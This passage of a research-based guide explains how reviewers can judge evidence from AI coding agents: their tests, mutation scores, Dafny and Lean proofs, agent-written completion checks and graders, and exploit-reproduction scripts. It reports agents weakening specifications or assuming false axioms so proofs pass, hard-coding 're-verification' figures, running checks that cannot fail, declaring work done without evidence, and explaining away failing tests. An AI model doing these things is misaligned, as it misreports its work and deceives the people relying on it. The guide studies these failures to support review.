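| Total | 504 | 496 | 1,000 |

The agent's tests passed in 389 of the 504 correct stages (77%) and in 349 of the 496 incorrect ones (70%). The likelihood ratio is 0.77 / 0.70, or about 1.1. A test that checked only that the function returned True or False had the same ratio in the leap-year table.

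When the agent had failed the previous stage, a passing run was even less likely to mean that the code was correct. Only 24.5% of stages with a passing last run then passed the hidden tests. The likelihood ratio hardly changes, though Wang and colleagues call the agents' tests least reliable at this point. After a failed stage, 22.6% of all next stages passed the hidden tests, or odds of 0.29 to 1. A passing run raised that to 24.5%, or 0.32 to 1, and 0.32 / 0.29 is again about 1.1. The prior probability fell instead, because the agents were building on code that was already broken. In 94.9% of stages after a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

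The tests written by the strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, were no better on this measure. The agent passed the hidden tests in 68.6% of the stages where the last run of its own tests passed, and in 68.1% of those where that run failed.

To check whether the hidden tests demanded things nobody had asked for, the paper's first author examined 60 stages in which the agent had tested every stated criterion and its tests had passed, but the hidden tests had still failed. In 34 of them, the first expectation that the code failed was explicit in a specification. In 12 it followed from the specifications, and in the other 14 from the existing code. Testing every criterion is therefore not enough if the agent misunderstands what a criterion requires.

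The ratio of 1.1 has a narrow meaning. A stage counts as correct only if it passes the whole hidden suite, so an agent's test may be good evidence for one behaviour even when the stage fails because of another. Agents also tend to keep working until their tests pass. A test that helped the agent find and fix a bug was useful, but its final pass looks the same as one from a test that never found anything.

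A failing test can be useful to a reviewer too, provided the agent doesn't explain it away. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing run, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or to an existing problem. Some of these explanations were probably right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing run passed the hidden tests. But the agent checked its explanation by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of the 321 stages.

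### Evidence that agents' tests catch bugs

Mutation testing gives a better impression of agents' tests. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) made 1,962 small breaks, called mutants, in code that agents had written for 271 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from open-source Python projects. They then ran several sets of tests on each mutant.

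| Tests | Mutants caught |
|---|---|
| Existing tests in the files that the agent edited | 45.6% |
| Tests that the agent added or changed | 68.1% |
| The benchmark's own tests, held out from the agent | 77.1% |

These tests are clearly not empty, but they add less if good independent tests already exist. The agents' new or strengthened tests caught only 102 mutants (5.2% of the total) that the benchmark's tests missed. But someone building a new feature usually has no such held-out tests, so the 68.1% is more relevant for them.

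Agents' tests caught two thirds of the planted bugs in Goel and colleagues' study but had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 in *FEATUREARC*. The two studies used different tasks and models, but the kind of bug probably matters more. Goel and colleagues planted bugs in solutions that had passed the benchmark's tests. That code was largely right before they changed it, and a test with the right expected value has a good chance of catching such a change. In *FEATUREARC*, the bugs were the agents' own. Among the stages where an agent's tests passed and covered every criterion but the hidden tests failed, 54.4% of the failures came from wrong logic or a misread specification. An agent that misreads the specification is likely to write tests that agree with the misreading. Agents' tests may therefore be much better at protecting correct code from later damage than at showing that new code is correct.

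A large number of tests isn't reassuring either. Chen and colleagues ran four models on SWE-bench Verified with prompts that encouraged or discouraged writing new test files. The prompts made the agents start or stop writing such files on 36.8% to 93.2% of tasks, depending on the model, but the number of issues solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Without these prompts, GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

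The study counted only saved Python files whose names marked them as tests, so an agent that checked its work with a quick command would appear not to have tested it. The study also measured whether writing tests helped the agent solve the issue, but a test that made no difference to the agent could still help a reviewer or catch a mistake later.

### Make the test fail first

The easiest check for a reviewer is to run the new tests on the old code. If the agent has fixed a bug, at least one test should fail before the fix and pass after it. A test that passes both times may still help protect existing behaviour, but it is not evidence that the fix works.

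The reason a test fails also matters. If the old code has no function called `discounted`, any test that calls it will fail, including the one with no assertion. A better check for a new function is to replace it with a stub that returns a fixed value, as *SWE Atlas* does with `return 0`, and see which tests fail.

A test that fails on the old code may still be wrong, because a test with a wrong expected value can fail on any code. *REAgent* (2026) counted a test of a reported bug as correct only if it reproduced the bug and then passed with the project's own fix. Tests of existing behaviour had to pass both before and after the fix. Only 12.97% of the tests that models wrote without extra guidance met this standard. The paper's method, which guides the model and lets it revise over several rounds, raised the share to between 23% and 46%.

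Agents seldom leave a record of a test failing before their fix and passing after it. Goel and colleagues found such a record in 8.7% of 5,439 solutions that included changes to tests. The rate varied widely between models, from 38.2% of solutions for GPT-6 Astra to 0.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. When the record is missing, the reviewer can usually run the test on the old code, which is still in the project's history.

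### Get expected values from somewhere else

A reviewer can also ask where the expected value in each important test came from. Good sources include the written requirement, a hand calculation, a published table and an older program that people trust.

Sometimes nobody knows the exact answer, but a relation between answers is known. Doubling the price should double the discounted price:

```python
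assert discounted(2 * 200, 10) == 2 * discounted(200, 10)
```

The faulty function returns 390 on the left and 380 on the right, so this test exposes the bug without anyone having calculated a discount. Other true relations can miss the bug. For example, a discount of 0% should leave the price unchanged, and the faulty function passes that test. Relying on checks that a faulty program can pass was a common problem in the finite element study, where GLM-5.2 took general properties, such as the symmetry of a matrix, as confirmation that its program was correct.

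A second agent can instead write the tests from the specification. Hamdi and colleagues tried this with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The testing agent received the specification and a compiled copy of the program, which it could run but whose source it could not read. Only the tester could approve the final version. In one case, Fable's first program matched a known exact solution to within about 10⁻¹¹, but Astra tried other loads and shapes and found several failures. Astra also moved the whole boundary of the structure by the same amount, which should move every point inside by that amount too, but one ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to an incorrect derivative. The corrected program passed all 27 of Astra's tests and then the benchmark.

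With Astra as the programmer and Fable as the tester, the estimated chance of succeeding three times out of three was 88.8%. When each model wrote the program alone in a single response, the figures were 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable. Some of the gain probably came from the pair being able to run and revise the code. Hamdi and colleagues didn't test either model working alone with the same tools, so the effect of separating the roles is unclear.

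Skill at programming is also a poor guide to skill at testing. Fable wrote correct programs in 87.1% of single-response attempts, the best result of 15 models, but on average only 49.9% of its tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones. Astra scored 82.4% on programming and 82.6% on testing. Oddly, when the two models worked together, they did slightly better with Fable as the tester, failing six of 85 attempts, compared with ten of 85 when Astra was the tester.

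### Work out a mutation score

The mutation score is the number of mutants that at least one test catches, divided by the number of mutants. A correct leap-year function is small enough to do by hand:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

Suppose an agent tests the leap-year function with two years, expecting False for 2023 and True for 2024. A reviewer makes seven changes to the function, one at a time, and reruns the tests after each. The last column shows the results with two more tests, which expect False for 1900 and True for 2000.

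| Change to the function | Tests for 2023 and 2024 | With 1900 and 2000 added |
|---|---|---|
| `% 4 == 0` becomes `% 4 != 0` | caught | caught |
| `and` becomes `or` | caught | caught |
| `% 100 != 0` becomes `% 100 == 0` | caught | caught |
| `% 400 == 0` becomes `% 400 != 0` | missed | caught |
| Everything after `% 4 == 0` removed | missed | caught |
| `or year % 400 == 0` removed | missed | caught |
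| `% 4 == 0` becomes `% 4 <= 0` | missed | missed |

The two original tests score 3 out of 7, or 43%. They run the function's only line of code, so their line coverage is 100%. Yet they miss the removal of both exceptions, which is the bug in the original leap-year example. Adding tests for 1900 and 2000 raises the score to 6 out of 7, or 86%.

No test can catch the last change. In Python, the remainder after dividing a whole number by 4 is never negative, so "equal to zero" and "at most zero" mean the same thing here. Programmers call this an equivalent mutant because it behaves exactly like the original. Without it, the scores are 3 out of 6 and 6 out of 6. No program can recognise every equivalent mutant, so someone has to read the mutants that survive and decide which are harmless. This is more useful than aiming for a particular score, because each of the others shows a specific gap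 in the tests.

Tests can get a high mutation score even when the code is wrong. Suppose the agent writes a faulty leap-year function, `return year % 4 == 0`, and copies the tests' expected values from its output: True for 1900, False for 2023 and True for 2024. The tests fail if someone changes `==` to `!=`, changes the 4 to a 5, or makes the function always return True. They therefore score 3 out of 3, even though they require the wrong answer for 1900. A mutation score is worth calculating only after someone has checked the expected values.

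### Run the whole program

A program can fail even when the tests of its separate parts are all good. In *FEATUREARC*, 273 attempts passed the hidden tests for the last stage of a feature, but 69 of them (25.3%) failed when the researchers tested the whole feature on the final code. An end-to-end test of a discount would put an item in the basket, enter the discount code and check the amount charged. It would also catch a checkout page that never calls the corrected function, a fault like the one in the refactoring where the program kept using the old code.

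A test has to run the version that the agent submits. GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula after its tests had passed and submitted the result without testing it again. One of the two set-ups that Hamdi and colleagues used accepted a submission if the latest run had ended without an error, but didn't check that the agent was submitting the code it had run. That set-up accounted for 14 of the 15 cases in which an agent changed its program after the last test.

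### Asking an agent to use these methods

It is tempting to put all this in the prompt and tell the agent to use property-based testing, say, or mutation testing. But an agent can follow such an instruction without getting the benefit. Property-based testing generates many inputs and checks that some rule holds for each. This code uses a real library for it:

```python
@given(integers(), integers())
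def test_discount(price, percent):
    discounted(price, percent)
```

The test runs the function on many random pairs of numbers and checks only that it doesn't crash. If it also asserted the doubling rule, it would find the bug almost at once. Similarly, an agent told to write its tests first can write them from a misreading of the requirement, and one told to do mutation testing can break a single line in a way its tests were sure to detect. An agent with a proof tool can prove properties unrelated to the likely bugs. The value of each method depends on choosing the right property, input or mutant, and using the method doesn't guarantee that the agent chose well.

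General encouragement is even less dependable. Chen and colleagues told every agent to "test edge cases" in their standard prompt, but the agents wrote a test file for anywhere from 2.4% to 98.6% of tasks, depending on the model.

It is more useful to ask the agent for evidence that a reviewer can check: the output of the run in which each new test failed, the source of each expected value, and a list of the surviving mutants. The agent can also name a plausible misreading of the requirement and choose an input that would give a different result under that misreading. For the discount, that would mean testing a price of 200 instead of 100. The reviewer should still rerun at least some of the tests, because an agent can also misreport a test run.

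## Judging machine-checked proofs and their specifications

Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs someone chose, a proof can cover every input. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) defines a formal proof as a mathematical statement and its proof, written in a language that lets a program check the proof against the statement. Lean, which many mathematicians use, is one such program. Dafny is a programming language with a verifier that tries to find the proofs itself.

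When either tool accepts a result, the stated theorem follows from the stated assumptions. As Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, it doesn't matter that an AI model wrote the proof, because the checker rejects an invalid one and the model has to try again. But the result can be worthless if the theorem is about the wrong thing or an assumption is false.

Here is the faulty leap-year function in Dafny, with a good specification:

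```dafny
predicate Leap(year: int) {
  year % 4 == 0 && (year % 100 != 0 || year % 400 == 0)
}

method IsLeapYear(year: int) returns (leap: bool)
  ensures leap == Leap(year)
{
  leap := year % 4 == 0;    // exceptions missing
}
```

The `ensures` line is a postcondition, which must hold whenever the method returns. Dafny has to prove it for every whole number and can't, because it is false for 1900, so the specification exposes the bug.

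### Ways to verify a wrong program

Several small changes make Dafny accept the same faulty function. The simplest is to delete the `ensures` line, which leaves Dafny almost nothing to prove. Replacing it with something trivially true has the same effect:

```dafny
  ensures leap || !leap
```

Another way is to add a precondition, which limits the inputs that the theorem covers. Suppose an agent writes "and" where it meant "or":

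```dafny
  requires year < 1900 && year > 2000
  ensures leap == Leap(year)
```

No year meets this precondition, so no input can violate the postcondition, and Dafny would accept any function. A precondition that some inputs meet can also hide the bug. With `requires 1901 <= year <= 2099`, Dafny accepts the faulty function because it gives the right answer for all those years. That proof is valid and may be all that a program needs, but a report that calls the function "verified" without giving the range is misleading.

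The specification can also repeat the code's mistake. If the agent defines `Leap(year)` as `year % 4 == 0`, as the code does, the proof succeeds for the same reason that a copied test passes. This is a particular danger when an agent writes a specification for existing code. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Model Checking* that a specification inferred from a function's body alone can mistake a bug for intended behaviour. Their system also examines the function's callers to see what they check before the call and how they use the result.

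An agent can also assume the part it can't prove. This is valid Lean:

```lean
def isLeap (y : Nat) : Bool := y % 4 == 0

axiom century_rule : isLeap 1900 = false

theorem leap_1900 : isLeap 1900 = false := century_rule
```

Running `isLeap 1900` gives `true`, but Lean still accepts the theorem because it takes every axiom as given, including this false one. In a Lean proof, `sorry` marks an unproved step, though Lean prints a warning. In Dafny, the attributes `{:axiom}` and `{:verify false}` can skip proofs.

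Finally, the proof can describe a formal model that differs from the real system. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) uses the example of a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 formalised an Anthropic software kit, mostly in Lean, and produced 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification.

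Even a proof about the code itself depends on the software underneath. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a Claude agent ran the program over 105 million times on automatically generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. It also found a way to crash lean-zip through its archive reader, which had no proofs. The proofs were sound and apparently very useful, but a user who opens a malicious file depends on the runtime and the archive reader as well as the verified code.

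### *Verified but Vacuous*

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much a verifier's approval can leave out. Their November 2026 paper separates three things that can fail, which it calls surfaces:

- Surface A is acceptance by the verifier. It fails if the verifier rejects the proof.
- Surface B is the link to the specification. It fails if no postcondition refers to the separate file that defines correct behaviour.
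- Surface C is the meaning of the specification. It fails if the specification doesn't capture what the user wanted.

For Surface B, the paper introduces an automatic gate that takes less than 10 milliseconds. A Dafny method passes if at least one of its `ensures` clauses names a predicate or function from the specification file.

The researchers first applied the gate to a method that another group published in 2025. In that method, a model writes Dafny code and a compiler turns it into Python. The researchers reran the method with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming problems, with ten attempts per problem. The last two columns give shares of the accepted programs.

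| Problems | Attempts | Accepted by Dafny | Had any postcondition | Passed the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten "verified" programs had no postcondition. Dafny had still proved some things about them, such as that they terminate, but no general claim about their answers. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people summarise such results, not the 2025 method. That method's example prompt also has no postcondition. It lists expected results, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs.

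The HumanEval counts also limit how much evidence Dafny's acceptance gave that a program would pass a stricter set of tests. Of the 1,640 attempts, 1,270 passed those tests and 370 failed. Dafny accepted 1,625 attempts, so it must have accepted at least 355 of the 370 failures, or 96%. Even if it accepted every program that passed, the likelihood ratio is at most 1 / 0.96, or about 1.04.

The researchers' own system, VCG, runs the gate while it builds a program, so every program it outputs as verified has passed Surfaces A and B. They tested it on two sets of Rust problems. On one, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests, and on the other, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) did. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could errors in translating Dafny to Rust or in the hidden tests.

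A more direct check of Surface C turns the postcondition into a small program and tests whether it can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the second set of problems, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (40.7%) also passed a group of checks that included this one and a comparison of the precondition with the intended one. The specification was therefore often wrong even when the code appeared to be right.

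The paper is frank about the gate's limits. A meaningless condition passes if it has a name in the specification file, and a meaningful one fails if the agent writes it directly in the `ensures` clause. The leap-year method shows both errors:

| Postcondition | Gate | Does Dafny reject the faulty function? |
|---|---|---|
| None | fails | no |
| `Leap(year)`, defined as the full calendar rule | passes | yes |
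| `Anything(leap)`, defined as always true | passes | no |
| The full calendar rule, written out in the `ensures` clause | fails | yes |

The 1.9% is therefore the share of programs that followed a particular convention, and some of the others may have had good specifications. The gate's convention doesn't affect the finding that 94.7% of accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition, so that figure is more informative. Sun and colleagues' system has a simpler safeguard worth copying. It counts a result as inconclusive if the verifier reports success but checked no conditions.

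### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

A project that Anthropic and the company Theorem announced in October 2026 is a good example of a verified result with clear limits. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. These tests already existed, so the agent that wrote the proofs didn't decide what counted as correct.

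EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 fuzz-test programs exits normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The proofs apply to the programs as compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors, and assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a formal model of how Linux behaves. The core of the proof assistant Rocq checked them.

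Trying to prove that the code does not crash exposed real bugs, so the specification was not one that any code could satisfy. It is still weak, because a function that returned immediately would satisfy it. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat.

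An image library that decodes every picture to solid grey could still satisfy the theorem, and so could one with a serious bug in a function the fuzz tests never reach. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the proof applies to the patched version. Someone running an older copy on an ordinary laptop, with several threads, has good reason to trust the library more, but has no proof about their own program.

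### How often formal statements have the wrong meaning

Mathematicians face the same problem when a model translates a theorem from English into Lean. A translation compiles if its syntax and types are valid, even if it doesn't mean what the original theorem means. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, gave 227 statements from university textbooks to an agent based on GPT-5.2, which produced 198 translations that compiled. Two AI judges rejected 67 of these, and a majority of human reviewers agreed that 54 of those were wrong. At least 27% of the compiling translations therefore did not match the original.

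In one of them, a condition never used the variable it was supposed to restrict, so it was always true. Another, about sets of matrices closed under multiplication and inverses, left out the requirement that the matrices have inverses. Lean's main mathematical library defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix met every condition and made the theorem false. A reader would have to know that definition to see the problem.

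Letting GPT-5.2 see Lean's error messages increased both the number of compiled statements that the judges accepted and the number they rejected. Without any tools, the model produced 54 statements that compiled, and the judges rejected 9. With error messages, it produced 203, and they rejected 76. The agent can get rid of an error by changing the statement until it compiles, even if this changes what the statement means. In the runs with error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of statements that took one or two steps, but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24.

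Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced statements that compiled about 95% of the time in a single attempt. The judge, GPT-5.2, rejected 54 of these statements, but two stronger models reviewed the rejections more closely and found real errors in only 4. Nobody reviewed the statements that the judge accepted, so the true error rate is unknown. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

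The many false alarms are to be expected when translators improve but the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of correct statements and accepts 10% of incorrect ones. If 30% of statements are incorrect, 79% of its rejections are right, but if only 1% are incorrect, that falls to 8%.

Models can also improve a statement when translating it, which is a problem when the purpose is to check somebody's argument. *FaithformBench* (2026) tested whether translators preserve mistakes and found signs that one translator, Goedel, often corrected invalid statements without comment. A proof of the corrected statement would then seem to support an argument that was wrong.

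### How to inspect a verified result

A reviewer should read the statement before the proof, together with every definition it uses. The statement and definitions are often a small part of the whole. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a Lean proof of 13 million lines, but the theorem fits in a line or two and involves only whole numbers and powers. Statements about software are harder to review. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs of security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, and the 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. An agent writes the specification under human guidance, and the system accepts other agents' proofs only if they match the approved version. Without such a rule, an agent that struggles with a proof can weaken the statement instead.

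The next step is to list the assumptions. In Lean, the command `#print axioms leap_1900` would list `century_rule`, and an unfinished step would appear as `sorryAx`. Most Lean proofs rely on one or more of three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, so any other name needs an explanation. Dafny has an `audit` command for the same purpose. Neither tool lists assumptions outside the proof, such as a correct runtime or an accurate model of Linux. The report should list those separately.

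To test a precondition, the reviewer can write a short piece of code that calls the method with a definite input:

```dafny
method TryIt() {
  var leap := IsLeapYear(1900);
}
```

Dafny must prove that 1900 meets the precondition before it accepts the call, so it would reject the call under both preconditions above. Trying 2000 as well would tell them apart, because the impossible precondition excludes every year and the other allows 2000. An input that matters is the best choice, since an easy one shows only that the theorem covers at least one case.

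The reviewer can then test the specification with a wrong program, much as mutation testing tests a test suite. If Dafny accepts a leap-year function that omits the exceptions, the specification is too weak. If Dafny rejects it, the reviewer should also check that the correct function passes, because a verifier sometimes fails to prove things that are true. lean-zip's theorem would hold even if the compression and decompression functions both returned their input unchanged, because the original data would still come back. A reader who cares about smaller files, or about files that other programs can open, needs a further theorem.

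Last, a person or a different model should state the theorem from the original requirement, without seeing the agent's version. If Lean can prove that the two versions are equivalent, a slip in one of them is unlikely. Failure to prove equivalence is weaker evidence of a mismatch. Zhang and colleagues tried an automatic method on 183 pairs of statements that the judges had accepted. It proved 113 pairs equivalent and left the rest undecided.

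Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, automate a version of this with Texas traffic and wildlife laws. A model translates a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver compares the two formal versions. Rules that failed the comparison had drifted in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as those that passed. But if the model misreads the law in the first step, it may preserve the error in the later ones, and the two versions can then match even though both are wrong.

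## Judging benchmarks, graders and completion checks written by agents

A completion check compares what an agent has done with a list of what it had to do. If the list has the same gap as the work, the check passes. This happened in one of the projects that Lee and colleagues examined for *Into the Unknown*. Claude Fable 5 was trying to improve a quantum algorithm by replacing one of its mathematical components, called a kernel. The model's written plan included eight runs, which would test four families of kernel at two values of a size parameter, 6 and 7. The script that launched the experiments scheduled only the four runs at 7.

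The agent then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, and the program imported its list of runs from the launcher. In outline, with simplified names:

```python
kernels   = ["cauchy", "beta0.5", "beta0.8", "beta0.9"]
planned   = [(k, n) for k in kernels for n in (6, 7)]   # 8 runs in the plan
scheduled = [(k, 7) for k in kernels]                   # 4 runs in the launcher

missing = [run for run in scheduled if not has_output(run)]   # the agent's check
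missing = [run for run in planned if not has_output(run)]     # the check it needed
```

The check, which also counted the project's other runs, printed "41 / 41 configs" and "missing outputs: none". A list taken from the plan would have shown that four runs were missing. The agent repeated the check in later reviews and got the same result each time. The check would have caught a run that crashed, but it would pass whether or not the launcher had left out a run. Lee and colleagues found no sign that the agent had decided to drop the four runs.

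Other agents in the study wrote even less useful checks. One finished with a table headed "independent" re-verification, which gave "105/105" for completed results and "180/180 exact" for table cells recomputed from the raw logs. The command that printed the table contained both figures as fixed text. The agent had recomputed 105 results earlier, but the table would have looked the same if they had changed since. Another agent counted how many of 136 simulated conditions changed category under a different assumption, and got zero because the column it was comparing was empty. It noticed the error only because the script then crashed while trying to take the median of more missing data. The corrected count was 107. A check should therefore print how many items it compared as well as how many failed.

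A reviewer can catch missing runs by taking the list of required runs from the task or the plan. *ModularRSI* (2026) describes a system that does this automatically. An agent had to build the video program FFmpeg so that it loaded three named libraries. The program it built loaded only one, yet the agent twice declared the job done without running a command. When an agent declares completion without evidence, the revised system shows it the acceptance conditions from the task and asks it to run the checks. In a later run, the agent wrote and ran a script that checked the libraries.

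### How well agents write graders

Writing a grader is harder than listing runs, because a grader has to judge solutions that its author has never seen. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 models write graders, using 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks. The tasks included cancelling restaurant bookings and fixing a bug in a Python project. Each model received the instructions and environment that an agent would get for a task, then wrote a program that returns PASS or FAIL for any attempt at it.

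The researchers ran the graders on 4,993 hidden cases. Of these, 1,566 were correct: a reference solution for each task, and variants that use another permitted method or format. The other 3,427 were wrong, and ranged from unfinished work to deliberate attacks on the grader. Two rates describe how a grader did:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the percentage of correct solutions that it passes.
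- The true negative rate (TNR) is the percentage of wrong solutions that it fails.

The benchmark's score is TPR + TNR − 100. If the grader always gives a verdict, it passes 100 − TNR per cent of wrong solutions, so the score can also be written as

score = TPR − (100 − TNR)

This score is the pass rate for correct work minus the pass rate for wrong work, so it is zero exactly when the two rates are equal. A grader that passes everything scores 100 + 0 − 100 = 0, and one that fails everything scores 0 + 100 − 100 = 0. A crash or timeout counts as an error on either kind of case, which can push the score below zero. The likelihood ratio of a pass is the first rate divided by the second, TPR / (100 − TNR), so a grader that scores zero has a ratio of 1 unless it never passes anything.

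| Model that wrote the graders | TPR | TNR | Score | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 52.9 | 15 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 27.4% | 95.4% | 22.8 | 6 |

Astra had the best score of the 19 models, and the worst was 10.6. All these ratios are far better than the 1.1 for agents' own tests in *FEATUREARC*. One likely reason is that the hidden solutions didn't come from the model that wrote the grader, so they didn't share its misunderstandings. Many wrong solutions were also easy to recognise, for example because nobody had started the work.

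The last row shows why a single number isn't enough to judge a grader. Doubao's graders fail 95.4% of wrong solutions but also 72.6% of correct ones, a ratio of 1.3, so a failure is almost no evidence that a solution is wrong. A pass is still reasonable evidence that it is correct. Using such a grader to block changes or select training data would throw away most of the good work.

The share of correct solutions that the graders passed varied widely with the kind of task. Averaged over the 19 models, it was 79.2% when the graders only had to check which tools an agent had called and with what arguments, 40.2% for code changes, and 27.7% when they had to judge the state in which an agent left a system, such as a shop's orders.

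### Graders that reject everything

All 19 models were better at failing wrong work than at passing correct work. Most of this difference came from graders that failed every case, rather than from healthy strictness. For the nine models with suitable records, such graders accounted for 88% to 96% of wrongly rejected solutions.

In a separate set of runs, Astra wrote graders for the 222 tasks under four conditions, and the results were more uneven than the averages suggest. Depending on the condition, 123 to 135 graders passed every correct solution, 69 to 76 passed none, and 16 to 23 were in between. Running one known-correct solution through a grader from Astra will therefore usually show which group it belongs to.

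A grader that resists cheating still needs this test. On code tasks, GPT-5.1's graders accepted no attacks, but they also accepted no correct patches.

### Self-tests that share the grader's assumption

The models could try out their graders before submitting them, and many did. For a task to fix a bug in the web framework Django, Astra's grader rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`. The file name was on the grader's list of files to protect from tampering, though nothing in the task forbids changing it. Astra tested the grader with a good patch to a different file, `query.py`, and with bad patches, and got the right verdict each time. But all four correct patches among the hidden cases changed an `__init__.py` file, so the grader rejected them.

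In another run, Astra wrote a grader for the same task without this rule, and again tested its grader with good patches to `query.py`. This grader passed all four correct patches and failed all ten wrong ones. The self-tests had therefore given the same results for a good grader and a useless one. Testing more patches to `query.py` would not have distinguished them, and neither would testing more bad patches, since both graders reject those.

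Yin and colleagues found that 16 of Astra's graders failed because they enforced conditions that the task did not impose. One grader used a list of keywords to recognise an order containing three office items. The list included "headset" but not "headphones", so the grader counted two items and rejected all nine correct solutions. Another allowed only certain database queries and left out one that the task permitted.

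For eight of the 16 graders, the agent had never seen its grader pass a complete correct solution, and it said in its final message that this part of the testing was incomplete. Someone who reads only the grader's code would miss that warning. The limit of 20 test executions per task may have contributed, because Astra often used them all while exploring. With high reasoning effort, it hit the limit on 77 of 127 tasks in one set-up and 98 in another. The researchers selected the 16 graders to explain failures, so this sample doesn't show how common each cause is.

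A reviewer can look for such conditions by checking whether the task states each requirement that the grader enforces. If the task leaves one out, the reviewer can write a correct solution that violates it and see whether the grader rejects it. For the Django grader, that would be a correct patch to an `__init__.py` file.

### From available to verified

Security researchers now use agents to reproduce known software flaws. The agent writes an exploit, which is a program that triggers the flaw, and a script that runs it and prints something like "VULNERABILITY TRIGGERED" if it works. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, examined how much such a message is worth, and distinguishes four levels of evidence:

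- **Available:** anyone can download the code.
- **Runnable:** the code completes its work on a clean machine, if necessary after small repairs to the set-up.
- **Signal-producing:** the run ends in a crash, a success message or some other sign of the flaw.
- **Semantically confirmed**, or verified: the sign matches the known behaviour of this particular flaw, disappears when the input is harmless, and disappears in the version of the software where developers fixed the flaw.

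At each level of checking, many artifacts go no further. Chen could access the code for 59 of 104 papers and tried to run 18 of these, of which 11 worked. Chen then ran all 102 cases from one benchmark. In the main set of 87 runs, 34 produced a signal. Only two of the 102 cases met every condition for confirmation, although Chen had not yet run all the controls on many of the others.

The controls exposed a lot of false alarms. The signal persisted in the fixed version in 20 of 30 cases, and with harmless input in 7 of 19. Chen used the fixed version to judge the scripts' own messages:

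| | Signal disappeared in the fixed version | Signal persisted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script reported success | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Script did not report success | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Total | 10 | 20 | 30 |

If a signal that disappears counts as genuine, the scripts recognised 6 of 10 genuine signals, a sensitivity of 60%. Sensitivity is another name for the true positive rate. They correctly stayed silent in 9 of the 20 other cases, so the specificity, or true negative rate, is 45%. The *VerifierBench* score would be 60 + 45 − 100 = 5, and the likelihood ratio is

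0.60 / (1 − 0.45) = 0.60 / 0.55 ≈ 1.09

The chance that a signal was genuine was 10 in 30 (33%) before reading the message and 6 in 17 (35%) after reading a success message.

Some scripts reported success for the wrong reason. One was meant to reproduce a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, but it passed an empty value to a function in a way that crashes any version of the library. The code contained the comment "simulate vulnerability". Another script wrongly reported failure for Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library. The exploit worked, but the script was waiting for a file that the exploit never created. In 58 of the 102 cases, the script named a different flaw from the one its folder was supposed to reproduce.

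The ratio of 1.09 is uncertain because it comes from only 30 cases, all from one benchmark. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 2.1. The comparison with a fixed version can also mislead, because the update source for some old software packages no longer contained the fix. In those cases, the signal may have persisted because the flaw was still there. Anyone who uses a fixed version as a control should first confirm that it contains the fix.

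### Flawed questions and faulty benchmarks

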